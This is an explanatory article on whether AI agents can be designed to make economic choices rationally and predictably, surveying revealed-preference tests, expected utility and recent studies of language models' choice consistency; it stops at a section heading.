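# Can AI agents be designed to make economic decisions rationally and predictably?

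## Delegated economic choices and what counts as choosing rationally

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts for someone instead of only answering their questions. Some of its actions are economic, such as buying a ticket, haggling over a price or moving savings between funds. In economists' terms, the *principal* is the person or firm that hands over a decision, and the *agent* is the system that decides and acts. A *delegated choice* is an economic choice that the agent makes without asking the principal about it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point to negotiation, lending and savings advice as areas where language models already do this kind of work.

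Whether people can rely on such agents depends partly on whether the agents choose rationally and predictably. "Rationally" has a narrower, technical meaning here than in everyday use, and mixing up the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

### What "book a good flight" leaves open

Suppose a principal types "book me a good flight to Lisbon on Friday". The agent finds a direct flight at six in the morning for 90 dollars, a direct flight at eleven for 190, and a flight at ten for 120 with a tight connection in Madrid that passengers miss one time in five. Economists call this set of options a *menu*. The principal hasn't said how many dollars leaving five hours later is worth, or how bad a night in Madrid would be. Whichever flight the agent books, its choice puts an implicit price on both.

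A longer instruction may still fail to capture what the principal wants. "Under 150 dollars and no dawn departures" sounds precise, but it leaves only the risky flight through Madrid, which she may well hate. More generally, as Buchanan and Foster point out, a principal cannot specify her preferences in advance for every unforeseen decision. A model's *default preference* is the trade-off it makes when its instructions leave that trade-off open, and the model acts on this preference whether or not the principal knows what it is.

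### Four properties that come apart

People who praise or distrust an agent's judgement may mean any of four things. *Capability* is how well the agent solves tasks that have a correct answer, such as adding up a fare with baggage fees. *Consistency* means that one fixed ranking of the options could explain all the agent's choices. *Predictability* is how well an observer can forecast those choices. *Fit* is how closely they match what the principal would want.

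An agent that always books the first flight on a list is highly predictable to anyone who can see the list, but it isn't rational. If the list is reversed, it books the flight that used to be last, so no ranking of the flights themselves could explain its choices. An agent that always books the cheapest ticket is predictable and consistent, but it is consistently wrong for a principal who would pay 100 dollars to avoid a dawn departure. An agent can also serve its principal well without being predictable. If she doesn't care which of two aisle seats she gets, for example, the agent can pick one at random.

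Capability is the one most easily mistaken for the rest. Buchanan and Foster argue that a language model capable of reasoning need not be a coherent chooser, because capability is measured against known answers, while a choice between a cheaper flight and a later one has no known answer. The agent can get every fare, timetable and probability right and still weigh sleep against money differently each time someone asks. Whether capability and coherence go together in practice is a disputed empirical question.

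### Utility and expected utility

Decision theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies choice, uses a few definitions to say precisely what consistency means. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) uses the standard definitions. A preference is *complete* if it ranks any two options, ties allowed. It is *transitive* if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The numbers only represent a ranking, so using them doesn't require assuming that the agent feels anything.

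When outcomes are uncertain, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the eleven o'clock direct flight has a utility of 70, and the Madrid flight has a utility of 80 if the connection works, which has a probability of 0.8. If a missed connection is a disaster worth 0, the Madrid flight has an expected utility of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0 = 64, and the agent should book the direct flight. If a missed connection is only a nuisance worth 50, the Madrid flight has an expected utility of 74, and the agent should book it instead. Two agents facing the same fares and odds can therefore choose different flights and both be rational in the technical sense.

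Theorists derive expected utility from conditions on choice called *axioms*. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version, these are completeness, transitivity, continuity (roughly, no sudden jumps in preference) and independence. An agent's ranking of gambles meets all four if and only if it follows the expected value of some utility function. Andrews (2026) emphasizes in *Revealed Rationality* that this equivalence lets a tester check rationality from the agent's choices alone, without knowing any right answers, and proposes turning failures into training penalties. The equivalence also makes the standard depend on which axioms one picks. For example, subjective expected utility, where the agent supplies its own probabilities, rules out a dislike of unknown odds that some people would want in a cautious system.

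### Catching a contradiction in purchases

Nobody can observe an agent's whole ranking of options, but a tester can observe its purchases. Suppose an agent stocks an office kitchen with coffee and tea, and their prices change from one week to the next.

| | Price of coffee, tea | Agent buys (coffee, tea) | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 10 | 8 |
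| Week 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 the agent paid 10 for a bundle when the other bundle cost 8. If more coffee and tea is always better than less, this reveals that the agent ranks (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2): it could have had (4, 2) and something extra with the change. In week 2 it did the reverse, and so revealed that it ranks (4, 2) strictly above (2, 4). No fixed ranking can do both. (The behaviour looks odd to the naked eye too, since each week the agent loads up on whichever drink has become expensive.)

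The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, forbids such contradictions in chains of any length. Purchases must not form a cycle in which each bundle is revealed at least as good as the next and the last is revealed strictly better than the first. The economist Hal Varian named the axiom in 1982, though Sydney Afriat had introduced an equivalent condition, "cyclical consistency", in 1967, according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024).

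Afriat's theorem is what makes GARP more than a plausible rule of thumb. Any agent that maximises a utility function in which more is better will satisfy GARP; that direction is easy. Afriat proved the converse as well. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then some well-behaved utility function explains every one of them. The check comes down to finding a utility number $u$ and a positive weight $\lambda$ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$

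$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\,(\text{cost of bundle } s \text{ at prices } t - \text{cost of bundle } t \text{ at prices } t).$$

For the kitchen this gives $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both weights are positive. A computer can run the same check on large sets of purchases with linear programming.

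Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the "more is better" assumption, or some similar restriction, any purchases are consistent with utility maximisation, because the buyer might be indifferent between everything.

### Scoring how bad the contradiction is

A set of purchases either satisfies GARP or fails it, and a single slip in a thousand purchases is enough to fail. Researchers therefore usually report the *Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1 for how nearly the purchases satisfy GARP. They multiply every budget by the same factor before inferring what the agent could have afforded, and the CCEI is the largest factor that removes the contradictions. In the kitchen example, a factor of 0.9 reduces both budgets from 10 to 9. The other bundle costs 8 each time, so it is still affordable with money left over, and the contradiction remains. A factor of 0.8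 reduces the budgets to 8, which leaves no money over, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference any longer and the CCEI is 0.8. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) interprets this intuitively as the buyer maximising her preferences as if her income were only that fraction of what it is.

An agent that scores 0.8 has not necessarily wasted 20 per cent of its money. In the kitchen example it did, since buying each bundle in the week when it was cheaper would have cost 16 instead of 20. But Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, builds a two-purchase example that also scores 0.8, where swapping the purchases between the two sets of prices cuts the bill from 2 to 1.3, a saving of 35 per cent. He also shows that the score doesn't always reflect how unstable a buyer is. In his example, Alice acts on one set of tastes in nine periods out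 of ten, Bob flips between two sets every period, and both score 0.8.

Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This can happen when a rejected bundle in a cycle cost exactly the whole budget, because shrinking the budget even slightly then breaks the cycle. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such exact matches very unlikely. The score also depends on how many chances the agent had to contradict itself, so an agent that has made only one purchase scores a perfect 1 whatever it bought.

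So a CCEI is reasonable for flagging inconsistent choices but poor for measuring how rational an agent is. Even a genuine score of 1 doesn't show that the choices suit the people they are made for. An agent that spends an office's entire kitchen budget on tea every week passes GARP, even if everyone there drinks coffee. Andrews points out that an agent can satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility while its probabilities and its utility function are both terrible.

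### Money pumps and Dutch books

The usual reason given for a principal to care about contradictions, even when each single choice looks fine, is that someone else can profit from them. A *money pump* is a series of trades that takes money from an agent whose preferences form a cycle. An agent holding a ticket on flight A might pay 5 dollars to swap A for B, 5 to swap B for C, and 5 to swap C for A. It then holds the ticket it started with, the principal is 15 dollars poorer, and the trader can begin again. A trader could also exploit the kitchen agent by buying each bundle in the week when it costs 8 and selling it to the agent in the week when it costs 10, making 4 on sales of 20. The *money pump index*, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes alongside the CCEI, measures this extractable sum directly. The argument assumes that the trader has found the cycle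 and that the agent keeps accepting the trades, so a cycle in the test data shows only that the agent is exposed. This exposure may be mostly theoretical for human shoppers, but a counterparty that can put the same question to a software agent thousands of times is better placed to find the cycle.

A *Dutch book* exploits an agent's probabilities as a money pump exploits its preferences. It is a set of bets that makes an agent with contradictory probabilities lose whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a minimal case, adapted here to airfares. An agent believes to degree 0.51 that the fare will rise by Friday and to degree 0.51 that it won't. It will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the fare rises, and another 51 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. It has then spent 1.02 dollars on two bets that together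 pay exactly 1 dollar. The encyclopedia traces the argument to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", which mentions it only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show. Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is safe from every Dutch book if and only if its stated probabilities follow the rules of probability. As with GARP, an agent can pass this test and still be badly wrong. An agent that gives a 99 per cent chance to something that hardly ever happens, and 1 per cent to its opposite, is still coherent.

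### How a language model picks an option

All of these definitions treat the agent as a box that emits choices. For language models one can look inside the box, at least in simple cases. A model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and it then draws a token at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. If the prompt describes flights A and B and asks for a single letter, the logits on the tokens "A" and "B" decide the booking. With $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$, the probability of choosing it is

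$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)},$$

where the *temperature* $t$ controls how much randomness enters. Leaving aside the sliver of probability that goes to tokens other than the two letters, only the gap between the two logits matters. At temperature 1, a gap of 0.5 in favour of A means that the model picks A about 62 times in 100 and B about 38. A gap of 3 gives about 95 to 5. Raising the temperature to 2 halves every gap in effect, so the 95 falls to about 82.

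Economists know this formula from their *random utility model*, in which a person assigns each option a steady utility plus a random shock and chooses the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the choice probabilities match the formula exactly, a result known as Daniel McFadden's conditional logit. Buchanan and Foster write out the proof for language models. They fix the shock on option $i$, multiply together the probabilities that each rival's total is lower, and average over all values of the shock. The resulting integral simplifies to the formula, with the logits as the steady utilities and the temperature setting the size of the shocks. If a model's internals are public, a researcher can read the logits after one question, whereas an economist studying people has to infer the utilities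 from many choices.

The match is exact, but any system that draws its outputs by this formula satisfies it, including one that labels photographs. The logits would be utilities in a useful sense only if they tracked the flights, even when someone reworded the question or shuffled the list. Buchanan and Foster accept this and treat the axioms as restrictions to test, not as consequences of how the model works. Even transitivity is automatic only within a single prompt, where each option has a number attached. Contradictions appear when the model compares A with B in one prompt, B with C in another, and A with C in a third. Their result is also limited to single-token answers. An agent that reasons for a thousand tokens before booking a flight makes a thousand random draws, and the formula describes each draw, while the booking depends on all of them.

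### Why temperature zero doesn't help much

At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest logit. Engineers who want dependable behaviour often use this setting because it removes sampling noise. The model's choice still depends on everything that affects the logits, including things that have nothing to do with flights.

Suppose a model scores flight B 0.2 higher than flight A on its merits, but adds 0.4 to whichever flight is listed first. A then leads by 0.2 when it is first, and B leads by 0.6 when it is first. At temperature zero the agent always books the first flight, so across the two orderings it books each flight half the time. At temperature 1 it would book B about 55 per cent of the time on average, so lowering the temperature makes the agent more predictable but slightly less likely to book the better flight.

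Real models show the same pattern. Buchanan and Foster presented pairs of investment portfolios to seven models in both orders and counted how often the same position received the higher score both times. This never happened when one portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk, but it happened in 14 per cent of pairs where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs with equal estimated utility. (These counts contradict the body of their paper, which treats position bias as confined to identical portfolios.) Letting position break a tie does the principal little harm. The 14 per cent is more troubling, because those pairs involve real trade-offs of the kind she delegated.

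### Two axioms with nearly the same name

Tests of language models often cover the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is a different requirement from the independence axiom behind expected utility, though readers easily confuse the two.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of choosing the first two unchanged. If an agent chooses flight A 75 per cent of the time and flight B 25 per cent, and someone adds a flight C that is worse than both and draws 4 per cent of the bookings, A and B should fall to 72 and 24 per cent, still a ratio of three to one. Within a single prompt the formula guarantees this, because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on their two logits. But adding C changes the prompt, and the model computes every logit afresh, so the odds between A and B can change even though nothing about either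 flight has.

Under the independence axiom of expected utility, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise a third outcome C, to one that gives B with the same probability, and otherwise C. An agent negotiating compensation for a cancelled flight might choose a certain 100 dollars over an 80 per cent chance of 150, but a 20 per cent chance of 150 over a 25 per cent chance of 100. Each option in the second pair is a 25 per cent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. The agent has therefore broken the axiom, and no utility function for money will reproduce its choices as expected utility. Its odds of choosing one offer over another might still stay the same however many bad offers the airline adds to the list.

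## The view that more capable models will choose rationally

The most optimistic view is that AI agents will choose rationally as they become more capable, without being specifically designed to. Many contradictory choices seem to come from simple mistakes, such as misreading a price, forgetting an earlier comparison, or failing to notice that two offers are the same but worded differently. A system that reads more carefully and calculates more reliably should make fewer of these mistakes, and developers are already working on both abilities for other reasons. If this view is right, principals mostly just need to wait for better models.

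### An early pass on the budget test

The first encouraging result came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had it divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 different pairs of prices. The goods were two risky assets in the risk version, money today and money in a month in the time version, money for the chooser and money for a stranger in the social version, and meat and tomatoes in the food version. The researchers ran each version 100 times at temperature zero and checked every run of 25 choices against GARP. They also gave the test to people.

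| Version | Runs with no GARP violation (of 100) | Average CCEI | People's average CCEI | CCEI with prices reworded | CCEI with 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Chance can't explain the numbers in the first two columns. When the researchers simulated buyers who picked random points on the same budget lines, 99.9 per cent violated GARP. GPT-3.5 also bought less of whatever became more expensive, and did so more reliably than people did.

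Still, passing a test with two goods and 25 budgets means only that some utility function fits the choices in one run, under one wording. And as Chen and colleagues note, when there are only two goods, a buyer who never contradicts herself between any two purchases can't contradict herself across a longer chain either. The test therefore can't show whether a model choosing among more goods would make choices that conflict only across three or more purchases.

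The last two columns of the table show that GPT-3.5's scores dropped when the researchers changed how the choices were presented. One change restated prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget the same. In the social version, the model even tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. The other change made the model pick from 11 options on the budget line instead of choosing freely. People's scores fell under both changes too, but by less. The researchers suspect that when the format was unfamiliar, GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split or all-or-nothing. They conclude that rationality can emerge "when decision contexts are simple and framed in specific ways". Someone who expects more capable models to choose rationally would reply that a weak model should be expected to fail like this.

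### Coherence over parrots and property rights

Answering that reply requires testing many models of different strengths. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, up to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed each model two events at a time, labeled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They repeated the question 20 times for each sampled pair, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

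They then looked for a single ranking behind the answers. Each event $a$ gets an average utility $m_a$ and a spread $s_a$, and the model's chance of choosing $a$ over another event $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_a-m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right).$$

The cumulative normal distribution function $\Phi$ turns a lead of zero into a probability of one half and a large lead into near certainty. This is the economists' random utility model again, with normal shocks instead of Gumbel ones. The researchers fitted the numbers on some pairs and used them to predict the AI model's choices on pairs they had held back.

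For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues predicted 92.0 per cent of the held-back choices, against 50.3 per cent for a simulated coin-flipper. Across models, this accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, with a correlation of 0.76. Preference cycles became rarer, and the researchers put them below 1 per cent in the largest models. (They also give the logarithm of GPT-4o's cycle rate as −1.61, which in base ten would be about 2.5 per cent, so the 1 per cent can't describe every large model.)

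More capable models also came closer to expected utility. The researchers asked about both events and gambles over them, then compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. A similar pattern appeared when the prompt didn't give the odds. For example, the utility models assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates, weighted by each one's chances. The researchers write that "as LLMs grow in capability, they also appear to form increasingly coherent value structures". The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the team works, also describes the preferences as increasingly predictable. The held-back pairs support this, at least for questions in the same format.

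This evidence is especially important to the optimistic view because it concerns choices with no right answer. It has weaknesses, though, and later researchers have challenged it. Pooling answers from both orders of the options cancels any bias towards the first one instead of counting it as an inconsistency. An agent booking a flight sees the list in only one order, so that bias can affect its choice. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, even the largest models named their own highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing delayed money as people do, on a hyperbolic curve. In people, this pattern is associated with planning to wait for a larger sum and then changing their minds as the date approaches.

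### Models that reason before choosing

MMLU scores measure one kind of capability. Another comes from training a language model to work through a problem at length before answering. Models trained this way are called *reasoning models*. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones, 20 in all, on three pairs of gambles.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
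|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

They also varied the questions by turning every gain into a loss, swapping the order of the options, and asking for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs and left the model to infer them. They asked each model 324 questions, ten times each, at temperature 1. They compared its choices with those of an imaginary *economicus* who always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

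The well-known commercial models split into reasoning models and conversational ones. The choices of the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with those of *economicus* at between 0.86 and 1. For the conversational models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. Swapping the order of the options, turning gains into losses and asking for explanations hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. The choices of the 360 people who took the test had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of *economicus*, on gambles chosen to bring out human quirks, yet order and framing swayed them less than they swayed the conversational models.

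The order result tests consistency cleanly, since nothing about a gamble changes when it moves from A to B. The framing result is harder to interpret, because a model's score partly depends on being indifferent to risk. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it picks A in the gain version as often as it picks B in the loss version. In the second pair, a cautious principal might well prefer a certain 3,500 to an 80 per cent chance of 5,000. She would also prefer a certain loss of 3,500 to an 80 per cent chance of losing 5,000, because the certain loss is smaller than the gamble's average loss and carries no risk. Picking B both times would score as total inconsistency, even though one utility function explains both choices.

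When the prompts gave past payoffs instead of odds, all the commercial models moved away from *economicus*, the reasoning models moderately and the conversational ones dramatically. Most open reasoning models also shifted a lot. This matters for agents because information such as a supplier's record of late deliveries comes as a history, not as a stated probability.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' decisions satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility. Across several model families and sizes, models that generated "thinking" text before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. The researchers concluded that using non-thinking models in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", and estimated utility functions only for models that think first. Their main test model, Alibaba's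 small Qwen3-4B, switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher. It took stated probabilities almost at face value and showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The newest commercial models that Ge and colleagues compared, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from late 2025. Anyone who applies the finding to the agents of late 2026 assumes that newer reasoning models behave like older ones.

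### Why mathematics might make the difference

Ge and colleagues attribute the split to training for mathematical reasoning. This is plausible because a sum has the same answer whatever the order of its terms, so training on mathematics should reward a model for extracting the quantities and ignoring how they are presented. The model would then treat a gamble with stated odds as another exercise. It would multiply each payoff by its probability, compare the results and answer with a letter, and the order and phrasing of the options wouldn't affect the calculation.

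Their evidence comes from open models that developers release in both a conversational and a reasoning version. For each version, the researchers fitted a simple formula with four adjustable numbers for attitude to risk, distortion of probabilities, decisiveness in gains, and decisiveness in losses. They then measured how well the formula's predictions correlated with the model's choices.

| Model family | Stated odds: conversational | Stated odds: reasoning | Past payoffs: conversational | Past payoffs: reasoning |
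|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

When the odds are stated, the pattern is the same in every model family. The formula takes only the gamble as input, so it can't account for effects of order or wording, and a high correlation means those effects were small. It shows little else, because there are only six distinct gambles to predict, counting gains and losses separately. When the models are given past payoffs instead, Qwen2.5's mathematical version is barely more predictable than its conversational one.

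The Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, allow a closer look because their developers also publish intermediate versions. Developers *fine-tune* a model, training it further to change its weights towards a chosen behaviour, in several stages. Olmo's first stage uses example answers, and the reasoning version already fits at 1.00 on stated odds after it. Ge and colleagues therefore suspect that the examples make the difference and see no systematic effect of the later stages. (With past payoffs, though, the second stage lifted the 7B reasoning model from 0.61 to 0.96.)

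However, according to their appendix, the developers of the conversational Olmo began its fine-tuning from the reasoning version as it stood after the first stage. That version fitted at 1.00, but after training on conversational examples it fitted at 0.80. So the training on reasoning wasn't enough by itself to make the behaviour last, and the deciding factor may be whether the model writes out the calculation before it answers. The comparison by Tak and colleagues suggests the same.

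Ge and colleagues found that conversational models often chose less rationally when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a one-sentence one, which seems to count against this view. But the prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and do the mathematics too late to affect its choice. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate cases where the model chose first from cases where it explained first.

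A firm that shortens an agent's reasoning to save money may lose the agent's consistency if that consistency comes from the written calculation. If it comes from the reasoning model's training instead, the agent should stay consistent even when it answers quickly.

### Computing an answer or having a preference

Each of the gambles above has a correct answer only if the principal is indifferent to risk. A model that computes average payoffs therefore suits many firms making small, repeated purchases, where good and bad luck average out, but not a household deciding whether to insure its home. A model could match *economicus* perfectly by doing arithmetic and still have no stable way to make trade-offs that arithmetic can't settle.

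A thinking trace published by Tak and colleagues shows how a model can go wrong when a question seems to lack a number needed for the arithmetic. They offered Qwen3-8B either 105 dollars tomorrow or 100 dollars today. The model worked out that 100 dollars at a realistic interest rate would grow to about 100.05 dollars by tomorrow, so waiting was better. It then looked for the interest rate, which the question had not given, wrote that "without knowing the interest rate, it's hard to say", leaned towards the money today, and finally answered "Indifferent". Real indifference would mean requiring 5 per cent interest a day to wait, which compounds to more than fifty-million-fold growth in a year.

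Other results in *Sparks of Rationality* fit that reading. Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer delays, which is backwards, though the 8B model got the direction right. Qwen3-4B also gave lower prices for selling an object than for buying the same one, the reverse of the usual human pattern, and strongly preferred known 50/50 odds to unknown ones. When prompted to act as though it felt fear, the model almost stopped gambling whatever the payoff, while its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A prompt can evidently transform a model's attitude to risk while leaving its choices fairly coherent.

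GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores in 2023 may have a similar explanation. Chen and colleagues estimated a utility function from its choices, with a weight $\alpha$ on one of the goods and a number $\rho$ for how readily the buyer swaps one good for the other. Across risk, time, social and food choices, $\alpha$ was between 0.50 and 0.51 and $\rho$ between 0.47 and 0.52, so the model traded meat against tomatoes almost exactly as it traded its own money against a stranger's. For people, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.51 to 0.74.

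When both numbers are 0.5, the buyer is in effect maximising $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the quantities of the two goods. The best purchase then divides the points between the goods in proportion to how much of each one point buys. If a point buys 3 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, the buyer spends 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. A program that copied the two exchange rates from the prompt and split the points in that ratio would pass GARP every time, without any preference between the two goods. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 worked this way, but such a shortcut would help explain why its scores dropped when the rates were no longer in the prompt.

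The results on the 500 events are harder to explain away, because the value of something like a parrot can't be calculated. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations, to predict an event's utility from its description alone. The probe did little better than chance on the smallest of Meta's Llama models, but on the larger ones it was nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to the models' choices. This suggests that large models represent something like a value for each event, and don't just form a preference when a prompt presents two of them.

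The larger models' rankings also grew more alike, which the researchers attributed to overlapping training data. A ranking learned from shared text can still be stable enough to forecast, so a principal who wants predictability needn't worry about its origin, but might worry about its content. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference that the model's answer to a direct question may contradict.

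## The view that rational preferences should be trained into the model

A model that grows more consistent on its own becomes consistent about whatever preferences its training happened to leave in it. GPT-4o, for example, would trade American lives for Japanese ones at a rate that presumably nobody at OpenAI chose. Some economists would rather choose the preferences first. They write down a utility function, work out what an agent with that function would do, and fine-tune the model until its choices match. A looser version is to train the model only to stop contradicting itself, and accept whatever utility function results.

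### Defaults that a rewording can move

Both versions assume that a model's default preferences can change. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, found that they change rather easily. The researchers had open models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters, play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A purely self-interested player would keep everything, but most of the models offered close to half. The researchers estimated that the models put more weight on equal outcomes than people in experiments usually do.

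When the researchers described the same decision as a currency exchange, with no social setting, the models often abandoned the even split and kept more for themselves. *Control vectors* had a similar effect. These are fixed patterns of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push its output in a chosen direction without changing its weights. Instructing the model to play a character had less effect. Steering worked less well in a job-search task, where offers arrive one at a time and the model accepts or keeps looking, and no fixed degree of patience fit the choices as closely.

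An even split is a poor default for an agent that bargains on someone's behalf, so that person has good reason to want it changed. Rewording the prompt may change it for one task, but only until someone rewrites the prompt again, which is the main argument for changing the model's weights instead.

### Two utility functions and 400 games

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried this on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, using a sequential prisoner's dilemma. One player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees that choice before making their own. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff $R$. If both defect, each gets $P$. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $T$ and leaves the cooperator with $S$, where $T > R > P > S$. Before training, GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time when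 it moved first, compared with 30 per cent for people in an earlier experiment, and changing the payoffs hardly affected this rate. Describing a self-interested or a moral character in the prompt didn't fix this.

The researchers wrote down two utility functions. Let $x$ be the agent's strategy, $y$ the strategy it expects from its opponent, and $\pi(x,y)$ its own expected payoff when the two meet, with an equal chance of moving first or second. The self-interested agent, which economists call *homo economicus*, maximises

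$$U_{\text{self}}(x)=\pi(x,y).$$

The moral agent, or *homo moralis*, maximises

$$U_{\text{moral}}(x)=(1-w)\,\pi(x,y)+w\,\pi(x,x).$$

The last term is what the agent would earn if its opponent behaved exactly as it does. This is a mathematical version of Kant's rule that one should act only as one could want everyone to act. Lu and colleagues set the weight $w$ at 0.5. They also fixed the agent's expectations at the rates at which people had cooperated: 33 per cent when moving first, 28 per cent after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection.

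One of their training examples has $T=90$, $R=81$, $P=38$ and $S=34$. A first mover can expect 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so the self-interested agent should cooperate when it moves first. When it moves second, it should always defect, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34.

The moral function gives a different strategy for the same game. Repaying cooperation with cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by about 1.5 points on average, given how rarely opponents cooperate first, but it would raise its payoff against a copy of itself from 62 to 81. So the moral agent should cooperate first and repay cooperation, but still defect against a defector.

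Lu and colleagues generated 400 such games for each type of agent, with random whole-number payoffs. They chose four-fifths of the games so that the best strategy for the intended type differed from what, for example, an altruist would do. They trained the model on examples that each contained the written calculation as well as the answer.

### How much of the function the model learned

Training had a large effect on play in the prisoner's dilemma. The self-interested agent always defected when it moved second, whereas the original GPT-4o had reciprocated cooperation 98 per cent of the time. The moral agent reciprocated cooperation 89 per cent of the time. Most of the exceptions made sense because they came from a game where mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while one copy exploiting another would have given the two an average of 50.

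The self-interested agent also cooperated whenever it moved first, even in games where defecting was the better choice. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it estimated that an opponent had about a 50 per cent chance of reciprocating cooperation and a 47 per cent chance of cooperating after a defection. Those estimates give an expected payoff of 27.5 for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and suspect that their training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was best.

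Two games outside the training set were harder still. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then either shares the proceeds or keeps them. Keeping them always pays more, yet the self-interested agent shared them 55 per cent of the time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points, and if the other rejects it, both get 10. When offered 15 points, the self-interested agent rejected the split every time, while the untrained model had accepted it in about half of the sessions. Accepting would have earned the agent more whatever it believed about its opponent, so on this offer the training made the model act less in its own interest.

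One possible reason is that the researchers limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for the kind of calculation that the training examples worked through before answering. Lu and colleagues also tried OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini without fine-tuning. These hardly ever cooperated except by accepting ultimatum offers, so they came closer to textbook self-interest than the model trained for it.

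At least the training did no obvious damage elsewhere. The fine-tuned model became better at resisting attempts to get around its safety rules, and its accuracy on short factual questions stayed about the same.

### Self-driving cars and shop prices

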